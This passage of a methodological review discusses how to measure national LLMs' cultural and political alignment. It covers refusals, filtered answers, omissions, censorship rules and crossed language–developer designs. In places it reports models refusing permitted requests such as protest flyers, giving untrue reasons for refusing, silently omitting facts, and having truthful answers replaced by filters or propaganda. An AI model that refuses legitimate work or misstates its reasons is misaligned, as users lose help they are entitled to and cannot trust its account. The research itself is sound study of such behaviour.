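Which model ranks first overall depends on how the average is calculated. Sarvam-M leads in the plain mean of all six parts, with 74.4 per cent against 72.1 for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 leads by 83.1 to 76.6 in the ministry's India Fairness Index, which leaves out cultural knowledge and one of the safety tests. Its advantage on the bias test, which makes up a quarter of the index, comes from two questions. If Sarvam-M had got both right, it would have ranked first in the index too.

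The framework is more valuable than these first results. The ministry has made it public, and the recommended minimum is 50 questions per task. A researcher could run a version with at least that many questions on Sarvam 30B and on models of similar size from elsewhere.

### Do national models know their own country better?

The study by Chae and colleagues puts this question to models from several countries. Their quiz, in which GPT-4o beat the Korean and Thai models, also covered China, France and Norway. These are the percentages of correct answers:

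| Questions about | National or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2 72B | 85 | 82 |
| France | Mistral 123B | 95 | 98 |
| South Korea | HyperCLOVA X | 72 | 88 |
| Thailand | Typhoon 8B | 46 | 73 |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3 8B | 61 | 95 |

Only Qwen beat GPT-4o on questions about its home country. The two lowest scores come from small models, so it is fairer to compare them with the Llama 3 model of the same size on which both were built. That model scored 47 per cent on the Thai questions and 62 per cent on the Norwegian ones, slightly higher than the adapted model in each case. The test therefore showed no gain from further training on local text. The Nordic model also comes from Sweden, so the Norwegian questions are not quite about its home country.

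Domestic origin did seem to help in Korea. The Korean model HyperCLOVA X scored lower than GPT-4o but about 15 percentage points higher than the large Mistral and Qwen models. Native speakers also rated how well the models' continuations of a Korean novel fitted Korean society, giving HyperCLOVA X 4.7 out of 5 and GPT-4o 4.3. GPT-4o did better than HyperCLOVA X on questions about everyday customs.

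These ratings came from only 15 people across six countries, all university-educated, and their agreement with one another was fair to moderate. The quiz is also limited because it includes some mathematics and science. The results support the modest conclusion that a developer's nationality does not show how well a model understands the developer's country, so researchers have to test it. The quiz also measures knowledge rather than values, and a model that can name the holidays Koreans celebrate may still give answers about divorce that most Koreans disagree with.

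### Who the human comparison group is

Requiring answers to more questions often reduces the number of countries a study of agreement can include. The map in *Measurement Validity* covers 88 countries, compared with 107 in an earlier study by Tao and colleagues, because it includes only countries with answers to all ten questions. Khan and colleagues also required complete answers, and the 15 countries that met the requirement did not include China. It is best to check that every question has data for India, Russia or Egypt before running any models.

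Small or highly educated samples are a different problem. In the 2024 study of moral choices by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 30 university students represented China. Even in a perfectly random sample of 30, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and students are not a random sample of Chinese adults. Wightman and colleagues compared ten models with 50,116 respondents and found that the models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated Europeans. If the same is true elsewhere, a comparison with students will make models' answers look closer to the national population's than they are.

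Wightman and colleagues also found that a respondent's country alone explained about as much of the variation in similarity to the models as 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Country and social characteristics together explained much more than either did alone. Comparing models only with national averages therefore misses a good deal of this variation, as would ignoring nationality.

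Zhang and colleagues sorted WVS respondents into five types by their values and found all five spread across countries in different proportions. A model that seems "un-Chinese" may therefore closely resemble a minority of Chinese people. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) averaged the WVS answers for each country and acknowledges that this can hide minority views.

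Comparing a model with individuals instead of an average avoids that problem but creates another. If a model answers $m$ and $n$ people answer $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with mean $\bar x$ and variance $s^2$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m-x_i)^2=(m-\bar x)^2+s^2$$

The first term on the right is the distance to the national average. The second is disagreement among the people, which no model can reduce. Suppose that everyone in one country answers 5, while half of another country answers 1 and half answers 9. A model that answers 5 matches both averages exactly, but its average squared distance from individuals is 0 in the first country and 16 in the second. The divided country would look badly represented whatever the model answered. Reporting both the distance to the average and the distance from individuals shows whether a poor match comes from the model missing the average or from people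 disagreeing with each other.

Researchers can also compare models with groups inside a country. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) uses the WVS to do this for groups such as Chinese Buddhists. For India, religion or region would be natural divisions, as long as each group has enough respondents.

### A government's position or its people's

Researchers can also confuse a population with its government. *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ju and colleagues, 2025) introduces NaVAB, a test of alignment with the values of China, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, as drawn from news and official text. The Chinese sources are the Foreign Ministry, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's study platform Xuexi Qiangguo and Hong Kong government press releases. The American sources are CNN and *The New York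 Times*, and the German sources are public-domain newspapers, which are generally old.

GPT-4 extracted statements of value from the articles. The researchers then looked for statements that contradicted each other and removed those that departed from a source's dominant position. For each remaining statement, GPT-4 wrote a question and an opposite statement. A model scores a point if it prefers the original statement.

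This procedure removes much of the disagreement that a survey would record. For China, it leaves largely the position of the state and the party, and for the United States, the position of two news organisations that many Americans distrust. Shi and colleagues found that models scored about the same on statements by the outlets and on statements by people the outlets quoted. They infer that individuals' values largely match those of official media. But the outlets chose whom to quote, so the similarity is weak evidence about the public's values. The researchers acknowledge that their sources may not capture the diversity of views in a country.

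The models may also have chosen the original statements because they recognised them as real journalism and the alternatives as machine-made reversals. On the Chinese outlets' own statements, GPT-4 chose the original 92 per cent of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 91 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B 87 per cent, but the American models are unlikely to agree with the Chinese state more than Alibaba's does. When the models answered freely and a GPT model judged which statement the answer was closer to, the same three scored 51, 42 and 48 per cent, no better than chance. Shi and colleagues consider the two methods consistent because scores fell by similar amounts across models and countries, but the near-chance results for open answers are a reason to distrust the multiple-choice results.

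Researchers testing whether a Chinese or Russian model follows its government's line still need official statements, and should label the result as agreement with the government. The most informative design would compare a model's answers with both the official position and a survey of the public. For China, this is difficult on the subjects where the government and the public might differ most, because the WVS answers on political systems are missing.

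## Recording refusals, filtered answers and omissions

Models, like survey respondents, sometimes decline to answer. Five of the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested did so. Evaluators often treat such replies as missing data and drop them. With regional models, this can discard the most informative replies, because the questions a model avoids are often the ones its developer or government cares about most.

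### How dropping refusals distorts a result

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions about its home government. The model refuses 40 of them, and 45 of the other 60 answers are favourable. If the researcher drops the refusals, the model appears to favour the government 75 per cent of the time.

Nobody knows what the model would have answered to the other 40 questions. If all 40 answers had been unfavourable, the true share would be 45 per cent. If all 40 had been favourable, it would be 85 per cent. For $n$ questions, $f$ favourable answers and $r$ refusals,

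$$\frac{f}{n}\;\le\;\text{true favourable share}\;\le\;\frac{f+r}{n}$$

The two limits differ by $r/n$, the refusal rate. The 75 per cent figure is correct only if the refused questions would have produced the same mix of answers as the others. That is unlikely if the developer trained the model to avoid subjects on which it would otherwise criticise the government.

The limits matter for claims about what a model would write if it always answered. Reporting all three shares (45 per cent favourable, 15 per cent unfavourable and 40 per cent refused) is enough for claims about what users receive.

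### Four kinds of non-answer

A model can fail to answer in several ways, which tend to have different causes. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) sort them into four kinds in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. The paper comes from the Ghent University group that also studied models' ideological ratings of political figures.

| Kind | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The API returns a moderation error instead of a reply | A message that the service blocked the request for safety reasons |
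| Canned reply | The same wording comes back for several different questions | A fixed sentence that suggests changing the subject |
| Written refusal | A second model labels the reply a refusal, and the wording is not a repeated one | A reply that explains why the model cannot describe the person |
| Silent omission | The model answers but leaves out something that at least 80 per cent of the models mention | A description of Stalin without any accusation of genocide |

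Noels and colleagues assume that errors and canned replies come from filters, and that written refusals come from post-training. Written refusals may vary between attempts.

Repeated wording in refusals is reasonable evidence of a filter but not proof, since training can also teach a model a stock phrase. When researchers asked DeepSeek about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, it apologised and described itself as a helpful and harmless assistant, a reply that either a filter or training could produce.

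Some refusals result from a lack of knowledge rather than filtering. Mistral's model declined to describe "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, citing the limits of its training data. A log should therefore have a separate label for replies that cite a lack of knowledge.

Replies to follow-ups are also worth recording. In July 2026, researchers asked Yandex's assistant, Alice, nine questions for Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026). Alice gave the same reply to three of them, about who started the war and who was responsible for it, saying that it might be mistaken and had better remain silent. One of these replies came in Russian, and when the researchers added "In English", Alice answered "Russia". It also called the conflict a war, with no prompting beyond the question itself.

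For each attempt, the log should contain:

- the full reply, even if it is blank
- any error code and message
- the time and the number of the attempt
- the kind of non-answer
- the reason the model gave, if any

Network failures belong in the log too, but they are not refusals. The simplest way to tell them apart is to retry the question later. If it keeps failing while the questions around it go through, a filter is the more likely cause.

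### Refusals in the Ghent study

Noels and colleagues applied their tests to the descriptions their group had collected for its study of ideological ratings. They kept 2,371 people with political occupations and removed the smallest models, which left no Arab models. The remaining 14 models had produced 156,486 replies. Of these, 3.3 per cent (about 5,200) were refusals. Another 8.8 per cent did not match the person described, and the researchers counted these as errors of knowledge.

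The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about people born in China than about others, but their highest refusal rates by language were in Arabic. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages.

The models also refused in different ways. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, while GigaChat, YandexGPT and, rarely, Baidu's Ernie gave canned replies. All the models generated some refusals themselves.

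Like Russian and Chinese models, Gemini refused questions about people from its home country: with Google's default safety filters on, it refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. The study counts this as a separate model from Gemini with most filters off. The two also have different version names, so the filters may not explain the whole difference between them.

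### How the study detected omissions

To find omissions, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash check each description against separate lists of international crimes, human rights and the UN's development goals. For every item, it recorded whether the description credited the person with helping or accused them of harm. If at least 80 per cent of the models that gave a usable description included the same point, the researchers counted its absence from another model's description as an omission.

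Ernie refused few questions about Chinese figures but left out more than most models did, so a count of refusals alone would have made it look unusually open.

But the evidence for that contrast is weak. In English, the models agreed on a criminal accusation against only nine of the 57 people born in China, so one omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Ernie, YandexGPT and Claude, which all had high omission rates, also wrote the shortest answers. Ernie's averaged 1,052 tokens, compared with 2,884 for DeepSeek's. The researchers did not adjust for length, and shorter answers leave out more on any subject.

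Another weakness is that the consensus comes from mostly Western models. Noels and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate omissions by the other models, but it can also hide them. When all 14 models give a usable description, at least 12 must mention a fact for it to pass the 80 per cent threshold. If the three Chinese models all leave out an accusation that the other 11 include, only 79 per cent mention it, and the test records no omission. A list of facts that historians drew up in advance would avoid both problems, though the choice of historians could also bias the list.

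### What Chinese and Russian rules require

China regulates the content of answers directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 sets a duty to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content such as incitement to subversion. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release.

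The standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation sets tests for these duties. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, a model passes if it refuses at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent, or 15, of a sample of 300 it should answer. A model that refused every political question would fail, because the questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system. The limit on refusals gives developers a reason to prefer careful or incomplete answers to refusals, although the standard does not show how any developer responded.

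Russia's AI law is much less specific. According to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026), its principles include "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law covers large models with at least 1 billion parameters. The State Duma passed it on 8 July 2026, and Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported the upper house's approval nine days later. It was due to take effect on 1 September, subject to the president's signature.

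*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, by the lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), describes a framework of only 13 articles, with the first detailed rules expected in autumn 2026. According to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), lawmakers left responsibility for what models produce to such later rules. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describes an earlier draft that would have gone further by imposing a duty to test systems for uses that could break Russian law.

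Older laws may matter more to a company like Yandex. Since March 2022, Article 207.3 of Russia's Criminal Code has made it a crime to publicly spread knowingly false information about the armed forces. It is unclear whether a court would apply it to a chatbot's answer, but it gives a developer a strong reason to be cautious about what its chatbot says about the war in Ukraine.

### Chinese models on Chinese politics

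*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of refusals about China. The researchers asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. They tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the other models in 2023.

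These are the results for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 8 to 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 0 to 2.8% | 6 to 10% (GPT models only) |

Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They classed an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the essential facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Researchers who recorded only refusals would count this as a normal answer.

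Pan and Xu think government regulation is an important part of the explanation, and they argue against two alternatives. The first is that Chinese models learned to avoid these subjects from Chinese text. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, which fits this explanation, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The second is that Chinese developers have weaker technology or different customers. If so, Chinese models should also do badly on less sensitive questions about China, but on 30 such questions the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller.

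The study also links refusals to timing. The version of ChatGLM it tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused far less often than the later Chinese models.

None of this rules out training text as the cause. What a model learns from Chinese text can affect its English answers too, and censors have especially targeted sensitive subjects on the Chinese web, so the text would also be thinnest where the models did worst. But gaps in the text should lead mainly to mistakes, and a polite refusal 60 per cent of the time looks more like the result of post-training or a filter. The evidence from timing is weaker because it depends on one model, whose academic origins may also have made a difference. Pan and Xu state that their study does not establish a cause.

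Liu and colleagues studied what triggers refusals by placing the same request in China and in other settings. Whether a request could mobilise people affected refusals more than whether it criticised the government. Chinese models refused mobilising requests more often even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media had a similar priority, which fits an explanation based on regulation.

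### Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another way to look for omissions. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's API to ask DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored.

Only 12 topics produced neither reasoning nor an answer. The API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and a blank reply for the other eight. For another 72 topics, or 11 per cent, the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords, although the reasoning contained at least one. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, produced either result.

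The 12 refusals reported by Qiu and colleagues are not directly comparable with the 36 per cent that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, because the two studies count refusals differently. If the model reasons about a protest and then writes only that it cannot discuss the matter, Pan and Xu record a refusal, whereas Qiu and colleagues place the reply in a separate group of 72. The two studies also used different questions. Researchers should therefore publish their definition of a refusal along with the rate.

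A second test in the same audit is less convincing. Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's text as the answer R1 should have written. Words such as "transparency" and "government" often appeared only in V3's version, which the researchers interpret as suppression by R1. However, "review", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve" were also among the words most often missing from R1's answers, so V3 may have been reviewing the pasted reasoning as if it were an essay.

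### Alice in three languages

In January 2026, the project Policy Genome published a test of six chatbots on the war in Ukraine. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026), by the project's founder, describes the results. Policy Genome asked each chatbot seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian about Russian propaganda claims, such as the claim that Ukraine staged the massacre in Bucha. According to Res Publica, two evaluators scored the 126 answers.

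In Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's account in six of seven answers and never refused. In English, it refused six of the seven questions. Nilsson-Julien reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that in Ukrainian it mostly refused or repeated pro-Kremlin claims. With seven questions per language, one answer changes a rate by 14 percentage points, but the difference in refusals between English and Russian is unlikely to be chance (p = .005). Someone who tested Alice only in English would have recorded mostly refusals and missed its endorsements of the Kremlin's account in Russian.

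Samokhodskyi also recorded the screen as Alice answered the English question about Bucha. A correct answer appeared, and then a refusal replaced it. This suggests that, at least for that answer, the model wrote the truth and a filter removed it, although the headline of a later article, Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI*, claims that Alice has "been trained to lie". The propaganda in Russian could come from training, a system prompt or the web pages that the assistant consulted. Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, which describes the project's method, states that the project does not aim to prove intent or causes.

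Alice refused no questions in Russian, which also differs from the Ghent group's finding that YandexGPT refused most often in that language. The Ghent group asked an earlier model to describe people, while Policy Genome asked a later assistant about disputed events. Neither result reliably shows how Yandex's models behave on other subjects.

### What weights, an API and an app can show

Researchers cannot observe all these non-answers by every route:

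| Kind of non-answer | Downloaded weights | Developer's API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or omission by the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error, blank or canned reply from the developer's filter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answer that disappears from the screen | No | No | Yes |
| Deleted conversation | No | No | Yes |

Pan and Xu mainly used APIs but also tried some services by hand. On Ernie Bot, certain questions brought up a suggestion to change the subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the history. They also mention that accounts may be suspended after repeated blocked questions, another form of censorship that their main test could not measure. A screen recording is the safest way to document such events.

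A model can refuse a request sent through one service and answer the same request sent through another. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through the company's own API but answered all 20 when the researchers sent identical requests through an intermediary. Eight of the questions were about the state-owned liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

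This is good evidence that the restriction was in Moonshot AI's service and not in the model. But the stored results contain only the successful answers, so anyone who reused them would not see the 20 refusals. It is better to store both attempts.

Other restrictions remain in the downloaded model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1 avoided political questions in several languages, as did models trained on its output. Liu and colleagues found that open-weight Chinese models refused requests more often when they concerned China. Putting the same questions to the downloaded model and the API shows how much of the refusal rate comes from the weights and how much the API adds.

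### American models also refuse selectively

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows that a model's refusal to criticise an authoritarian government is not a sign that the model comes from an authoritarian country. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek in March 2026. It asked them in English for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places.

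On average, the models refused 14 per cent of these requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They refused 34 per cent of those about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the authorities enforce laws against criticism. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
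| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The increase was about as large for Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 as for the DeepSeek models, and larger for Claude. If the Board had tested only DeepSeek, it could easily have attributed the pattern to Chinese censorship. The Board used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with their optional filters switched off, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. The Board does not claim to know what caused the increase.

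The reasons models gave for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer against Xi Jinping and said it would not make one against any political leader, but it made flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III in all five attempts.

The Board's table comparing refusals about Taiwan with those about the other permissive places needs correcting before it is reused, because its rates for several models contradict the rest of the report. For example, the table gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25 per cent refusal rate for Taiwan, but according to the text it refused none of these requests. The figures agree if the DeepSeek and Gemini rows were swapped with each other, and the two GPT rows were too. In that case, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 25 per cent of requests about Taiwan, compared with about 3 per cent for the other four places.

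The Board defines refusal more broadly than the Ghent group does. It counts poems without criticism and, for yes-or-no questions, balanced answers that reach no conclusion. Its refusal rate of 34 per cent is therefore not comparable with the Ghent group's 3.3 per cent. Another 476 of the planned 14,000 requests failed for technical reasons. The Board recorded these separately and checked that they did not cluster in a way that suggested filtering.

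In a second part of the study, the Board asked for a yes or no on whether a leader or institution was doing a good job, deserved support, or gave people good reasons to protest. The models refused 41 per cent of these questions for both groups of places. The Board then calculated favourable shares from the remaining answers only, so the limits from the start of this section apply. Each model had up to 60 such questions per place:

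| Model and place | Answered | Favourable among answers | Possible range over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on China | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on China | 31 | 3% | 2 to 50% |
| GPT-5 mini on Taiwan | 34 | 56% | 32 to 75% |
| Grok 4 Fast on Taiwan | 59 | 49% | 48 to 50% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 gave more favourable answers about China than Claude did, and this would hold however Claude had answered the questions it left open. Advice against protesting counted as favourable, though some of it may reflect concern for the user's safety. When models gave this advice about restrictive governments, 57 per cent of their explanations mentioned risk.

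The data cannot show whether GPT-5 mini or Grok 4 Fast is more favourable to Taiwan. GPT-5 mini ranks ahead in the published percentages, but it left 26 questions without a usable answer, so its possible range extends well below and well above Grok's.

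## Separating the developer's influence from language and base model

Researchers who compare countries often question each model in the main language of its developer's country. Buyl and colleagues, for example, compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English to show the combined effect of language and region, which they consider closely intertwined. This comparison gives a fair idea of what people in the two countries might read, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from the developers, because the developer and the language change together.

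### The crossed design

Putting every question to every model in both languages separates the two influences. Statisticians call this a crossed design, since each group of developers appears with each language. Suppose a score measures the share of answers that favour the Chinese government. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Questions in English | Questions in Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
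| American models | .30 | .36 | .33 |
| Chinese models | .34 | .52 | .43 |
| Average | .32 | .44 | |

The developer effect is the difference between the two groups of models, averaged over both languages (.43 − .33 = .10). The language effect is the difference between scores in Chinese and in English, averaged over both groups (.44 − .32 = .12). The interaction is the difference between the two groups' language effects. Chinese models score .18 higher in Chinese than in English and American models score .06 higher, so the interaction is .18 − .06 = .12.

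A researcher who tested each group only in its home language would see two of the four scores, .52 and .30, and report a gap of .22. In any table of this shape, that gap is the developer effect and the language effect added together:

$$.52-.30=\underbrace{.10}_{\text{developer}}+\underbrace{.12}_{\text{language}}=.22$$

Attributing the whole .22 to Chinese developers would make their influence look more than twice as large as it is. The error would be even larger if both groups scored .30 in English and .52 in Chinese, because the home-language gap would still be .22 although the developers made no difference.

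The interaction cancels out of this sum, so the home-language comparison cannot detect it. In the example, the developer effect of .10 is the average of a small gap in English (.04) and a large one in Chinese (.16), so someone who tested only in English would conclude that developers hardly matter. Researchers should therefore publish all four scores as well as the averages.

An interaction like this could arise because Chinese companies control answers in Chinese most strictly, or because their models learned from more Chinese text. The crossed design measures the interaction but does not identify its cause.

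In practice, some cells of the table may stay empty. YandexGPT officially supports only Russian and English, so a study that includes it should compare all its models in those two languages. Pan and Xu questioned Baidu's Ernie Bot only in Chinese, so its answers cannot be used to estimate the language effect. The Llama 2 models they tested sometimes replied in English to Chinese questions. Such replies do not fit cleanly in either column, so it is worth recording the language of each reply.

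### How far language alone changes answers

Several studies put the same questions to the same models in different languages, which keeps the developer constant. Waight and colleagues asked American models about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and in English. They translated each pair of answers from GPT-3.5 into one language, and nine research assistants chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government without knowing which language each prompt had been in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language prompt 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time, so prompting in Chinese did not make the answers more positive in general.

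With a language model as the judge, the figure ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. A home-language comparison would count this friendliness in Chinese as part of the Chinese developers' influence, even though American companies made these models.

Waight and colleagues also found this pattern beyond China when they examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its main language's speakers. In countries with less media freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This is a correlation between countries, but it is consistent with the team's experiments with Chinese state media.

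Models' answers about the war in Ukraine also differ by language. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, September 2026) measured how far GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. Each language's score, on a scale from −100 to 100, was the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. The scores favoured Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in Ukrainian (−70) than in Russian (−45). Across 35 countries, answers in the official languages leaned more towards Russia where the public viewed Russia more favourably (r = .57).

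The figures for small languages are harder to interpret. The balance closest to Russia's side was −27, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. A model that did not understand the statements would probably agree with both sides about equally and score near 0, which would look like sympathy for Russia. But poor comprehension probably does not explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since the web contains a great deal of Russian text.

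*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) used the crossed design on a larger scale, testing 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, healthcare and democracy. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten in response to a neutral request. A statistical classifier then placed the neutral passages on a line between the model's own passages for and against. The researchers call the average position of the neutral passages the neutral point.

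They divided the variation in neutral points among its sources:

| Source | Share of systematic variation |
|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 62% |
| Topic | 26% |
| Model, alone or in combination | 12% |

Language explained about five times as much as the choice of model. Nearly all of the effect of language depended on the topic, so researchers could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount for each language.

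The 62 per cent is a share of the systematic variation, which made up only 12 per cent of all the variation between passages. The other 88 per cent came from differences within a single combination of model, language and topic, mostly between differently worded prompts.

The result is also weaker evidence about developers' politics than it might seem, because the classifier compares each model's neutral passages with that model's own arguments. If a developer's training moved all three kinds of passage towards a government's position by the same amount, the neutral point would stay where it was. The nine developers came from the United States, Canada, France, China and South Korea, so none was Russian, Indian or Arab, although the languages included Russian, Hindi and Arabic.

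The developer matters more on other measures. Pan and Xu found that refusals to answer questions about Chinese politics differed much more between Chinese and American models than between languages. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, found that the developer's origin, the language and the issue had nearly equal effects on answers about tensions between the United States and China. They tested the models on each proposition and its reverse. A model that agrees both that China is more at fault and that the United States is more at fault scores as neutral, so a tendency to agree with any statement is not counted as an opinion.

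Every model in that study, including the American ones, leaned further towards China in Mandarin. Guey and colleagues describe the three effects as additive, meaning they found little of the interaction in the invented example. But Haslett and colleagues found that language and developer both had small effects on broad moral surveys. Neither influence is larger in general, so researchers have to measure both for the questions they care about.

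Some studies do find an interaction between developer and language. *Friend or Foe* (Kamińska and Klynina, June 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and three models that other teams had made from it: Saiga for Russian, Lapa for Ukrainian, and MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute made for Ukrainian users. The prompts gave two accounts of each of ten disputed subjects, such as Ukrainian nationhood and the Bucha massacre, and asked the models to divide 100 per cent between them. When the prompts asked for a structured analysis, Saiga gave the internationally recognised account more weight than Lapa did. The gap averaged 15 points in English, 19 in Ukrainian and 27.5 in Russian, so testing only in English would have missed almost half of the gap found in Russian.

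Language also matters in Chinese models' answers about other countries. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, these models sometimes recite China's official positions when asked about human rights or ethnic minorities elsewhere. Significant use of this framing was 24 per cent in English and 59 per cent in another language.

### A prompt language does not stand for a population

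Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether a model questioned in Danish, for example, answers more as Danes do. They prompted three Gemma and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, asking each to imagine the replies of a group of survey respondents without naming a country. They then compared the share of imagined respondents in favour of each position with data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

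Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the corresponding populations better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this held only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched worse. Consistency, meaning how similar a model's positions were when the researchers repeated the questions, was a stronger predictor than language skill. Part of that relationship is mathematical, since answers that vary at random cannot correlate strongly with anything. With six models from two American companies, the study cannot establish a general rule, but it is enough to reject the idea that language skill reliably brings cultural fit.

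Some of what looks like a cultural difference may be weaker performance in some languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models on moral dilemmas in six languages. One of its test sets contains judgements collected separately from speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement with the majority, the models scored .75 in English, .62 in Chinese, .57 in Russian, .47 in Arabic and .32 in Hindi. On another set, labelled by Chinese annotators, the models did best in Russian. The models' answers changed with the language but did not move reliably towards the judgements of its speakers.

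A study can check for this problem by asking in every language a few questions that have undisputed answers. If a model gets many of them wrong in Hindi, its answers to moral questions in Hindi are weak evidence of different values.

People's language is also a crude guide to their culture. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. In recruiting them, the researchers considered nationality, residence, family background and self-described identity as well as language, because no single attribute establishes which community a person belongs to.

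Translation is another difficulty, because a language effect includes the effect of the translator's word choices. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated how much wording matters by swapping near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within one language. This moved the neutral point by .163 units, compared with .284 for changing the language and .085 for changing the model. Wording mattered less than language, but enough that translation can't be ignored. Using two independent translations for each language would show which differences remain when the wording changes.

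### Developers are the sample

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English and two written forms of Chinese, using 7,200 answers. That is enough to describe the two models, but the study can't isolate the influence of a developer's country because it includes only one developer from each. Anything peculiar to DeepSeek will look like an effect of its country, and asking the same two models more questions would not fix this.

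A test by NIST, the American standards agency, is similarly unbalanced. NIST questioned GPT-5 and models from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in four languages about the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. OpenAI was the only American company whose models were included.

To see how many developers a study needs, return to the developer effect of .10. Suppose the scores of developers within a region have a standard deviation of .08, and each model answers so many questions that chance variation between replies is negligible. With $k$ developers in each of two regions, the 95 per cent interval around the effect is

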